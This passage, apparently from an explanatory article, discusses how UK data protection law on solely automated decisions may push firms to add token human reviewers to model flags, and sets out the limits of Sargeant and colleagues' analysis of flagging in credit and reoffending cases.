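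Data protection law may encourage firms to flag cases for human review just to avoid legal duties. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, people subject to significant, solely automated decisions have rights, including the right to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. These safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. A firm might therefore add flags and a reviewer who approves nearly everything. Sargeant and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to record why they agreed or disagreed with the model.

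Their analysis rests on two case studies, consumer credit and the risk of reoffending, so it does not settle how the law would treat a hiring tool or a skin model. They also did not test how lenders or judges respond to flags, so the analysis does not show whether flags improve decisions. In the transcript-editing experiment described earlier, flags on uncertain words made almost no difference to how many errors people corrected. Sargeant and colleagues call for studies of whether flags lead people to override a model more often for some groups than for others.
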